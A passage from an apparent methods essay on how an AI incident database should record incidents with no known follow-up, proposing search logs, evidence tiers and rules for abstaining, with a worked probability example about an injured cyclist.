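An entry with a known lawsuit, settlement or recall needs none of these labels, because it can record the development itself. If the company settled without admitting anything, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged. Calling such a case "closed" would mislead readers unless someone has also established that the system is no longer hurting people. Horizon, for example, went on harming branch staff after the 2004 settlement.

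Atherton and McGregor provide a template for the database's optional notes, with a date, the name of whoever acted and what they did, but they don't provide one for recording a search that found nothing. A separate field would be better than a note because researchers could count the answers. Every existing entry could default to "Not searched", so nobody would have to review more than a thousand old incidents before introducing the field.

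Recording how the editor reached the label would also help. According to Paeth and colleagues, the scheme that marks technical causes as known or potential also stores passages from the reports and the annotator's reasons, and later reviewers can upgrade or downgrade a judgement. A search log would let them review a judgement about missing follow-up in the same way. If the log showed that an editor had searched only national newspapers, the next person could start with the county court.

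### Evidence tiers and the option to abstain

The four tiers of evidence that Mengesha and colleagues use are meant for estimating total harm, but they have rough equivalents for one incident.

| Tier | For a total | For one quiet incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | A document that states how the matter ended |
| 2 | An estimate from several partial sources | Several searches with estimated coverage |
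| 3 | A range from experts | An informed guess, for example from an injury lawyer |
| 4 | Abstain | "The evidence does not support a conclusion" |

"Closed, no further harm found" belongs in the first tier, and "no follow-up found" usually belongs in the second or third. "Not searched" doesn't fit any tier, because even people who abstain do so only after trying to make an estimate.

The software that Mengesha and colleagues built follows a similar principle. It marks whether each incident matches the question as true, false or indeterminate, and it is instructed to mark uncertain cases "indeterminate" rather than "false". It also reports no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database's two matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2024 would be too few.

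Two of their rules need adapting for a single incident. They base their overall confidence on the weaker of two estimates, one for harm and one for exposure (the number of opportunities for harm). Similarly, in the cyclist's case, a thorough docket search cannot make up for the lack of a good search for a private settlement. A searcher could be fairly confident that there was no public consequence and still abstain from judging whether the company paid.

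Their rule of abstaining when a range spans more than a factor of 100 is too lenient for probabilities. Across the four starting points in the earlier table, the chance that something further happened runs from 0.04 to 0.52. The rule would allow an estimate here because the range spans only a factor of about 12, even though it runs from "almost certainly nothing" to "more likely than not".

A better rule for one incident is to abstain when reasonable inputs would lead to different decisions. Suppose a researcher calls an incident probably harmless if the chance of a public consequence or private settlement is below 0.2. If the first report described a broken wrist, that chance is 0.15 under the original priors, or 0.20 if all three searches may have failed together. The researcher should then report that the searches found nothing and that the outcome is unknown. If the first report had described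 only a bruise, both estimates would be well below 0.2, and "probably harmless" would be a fair conclusion.
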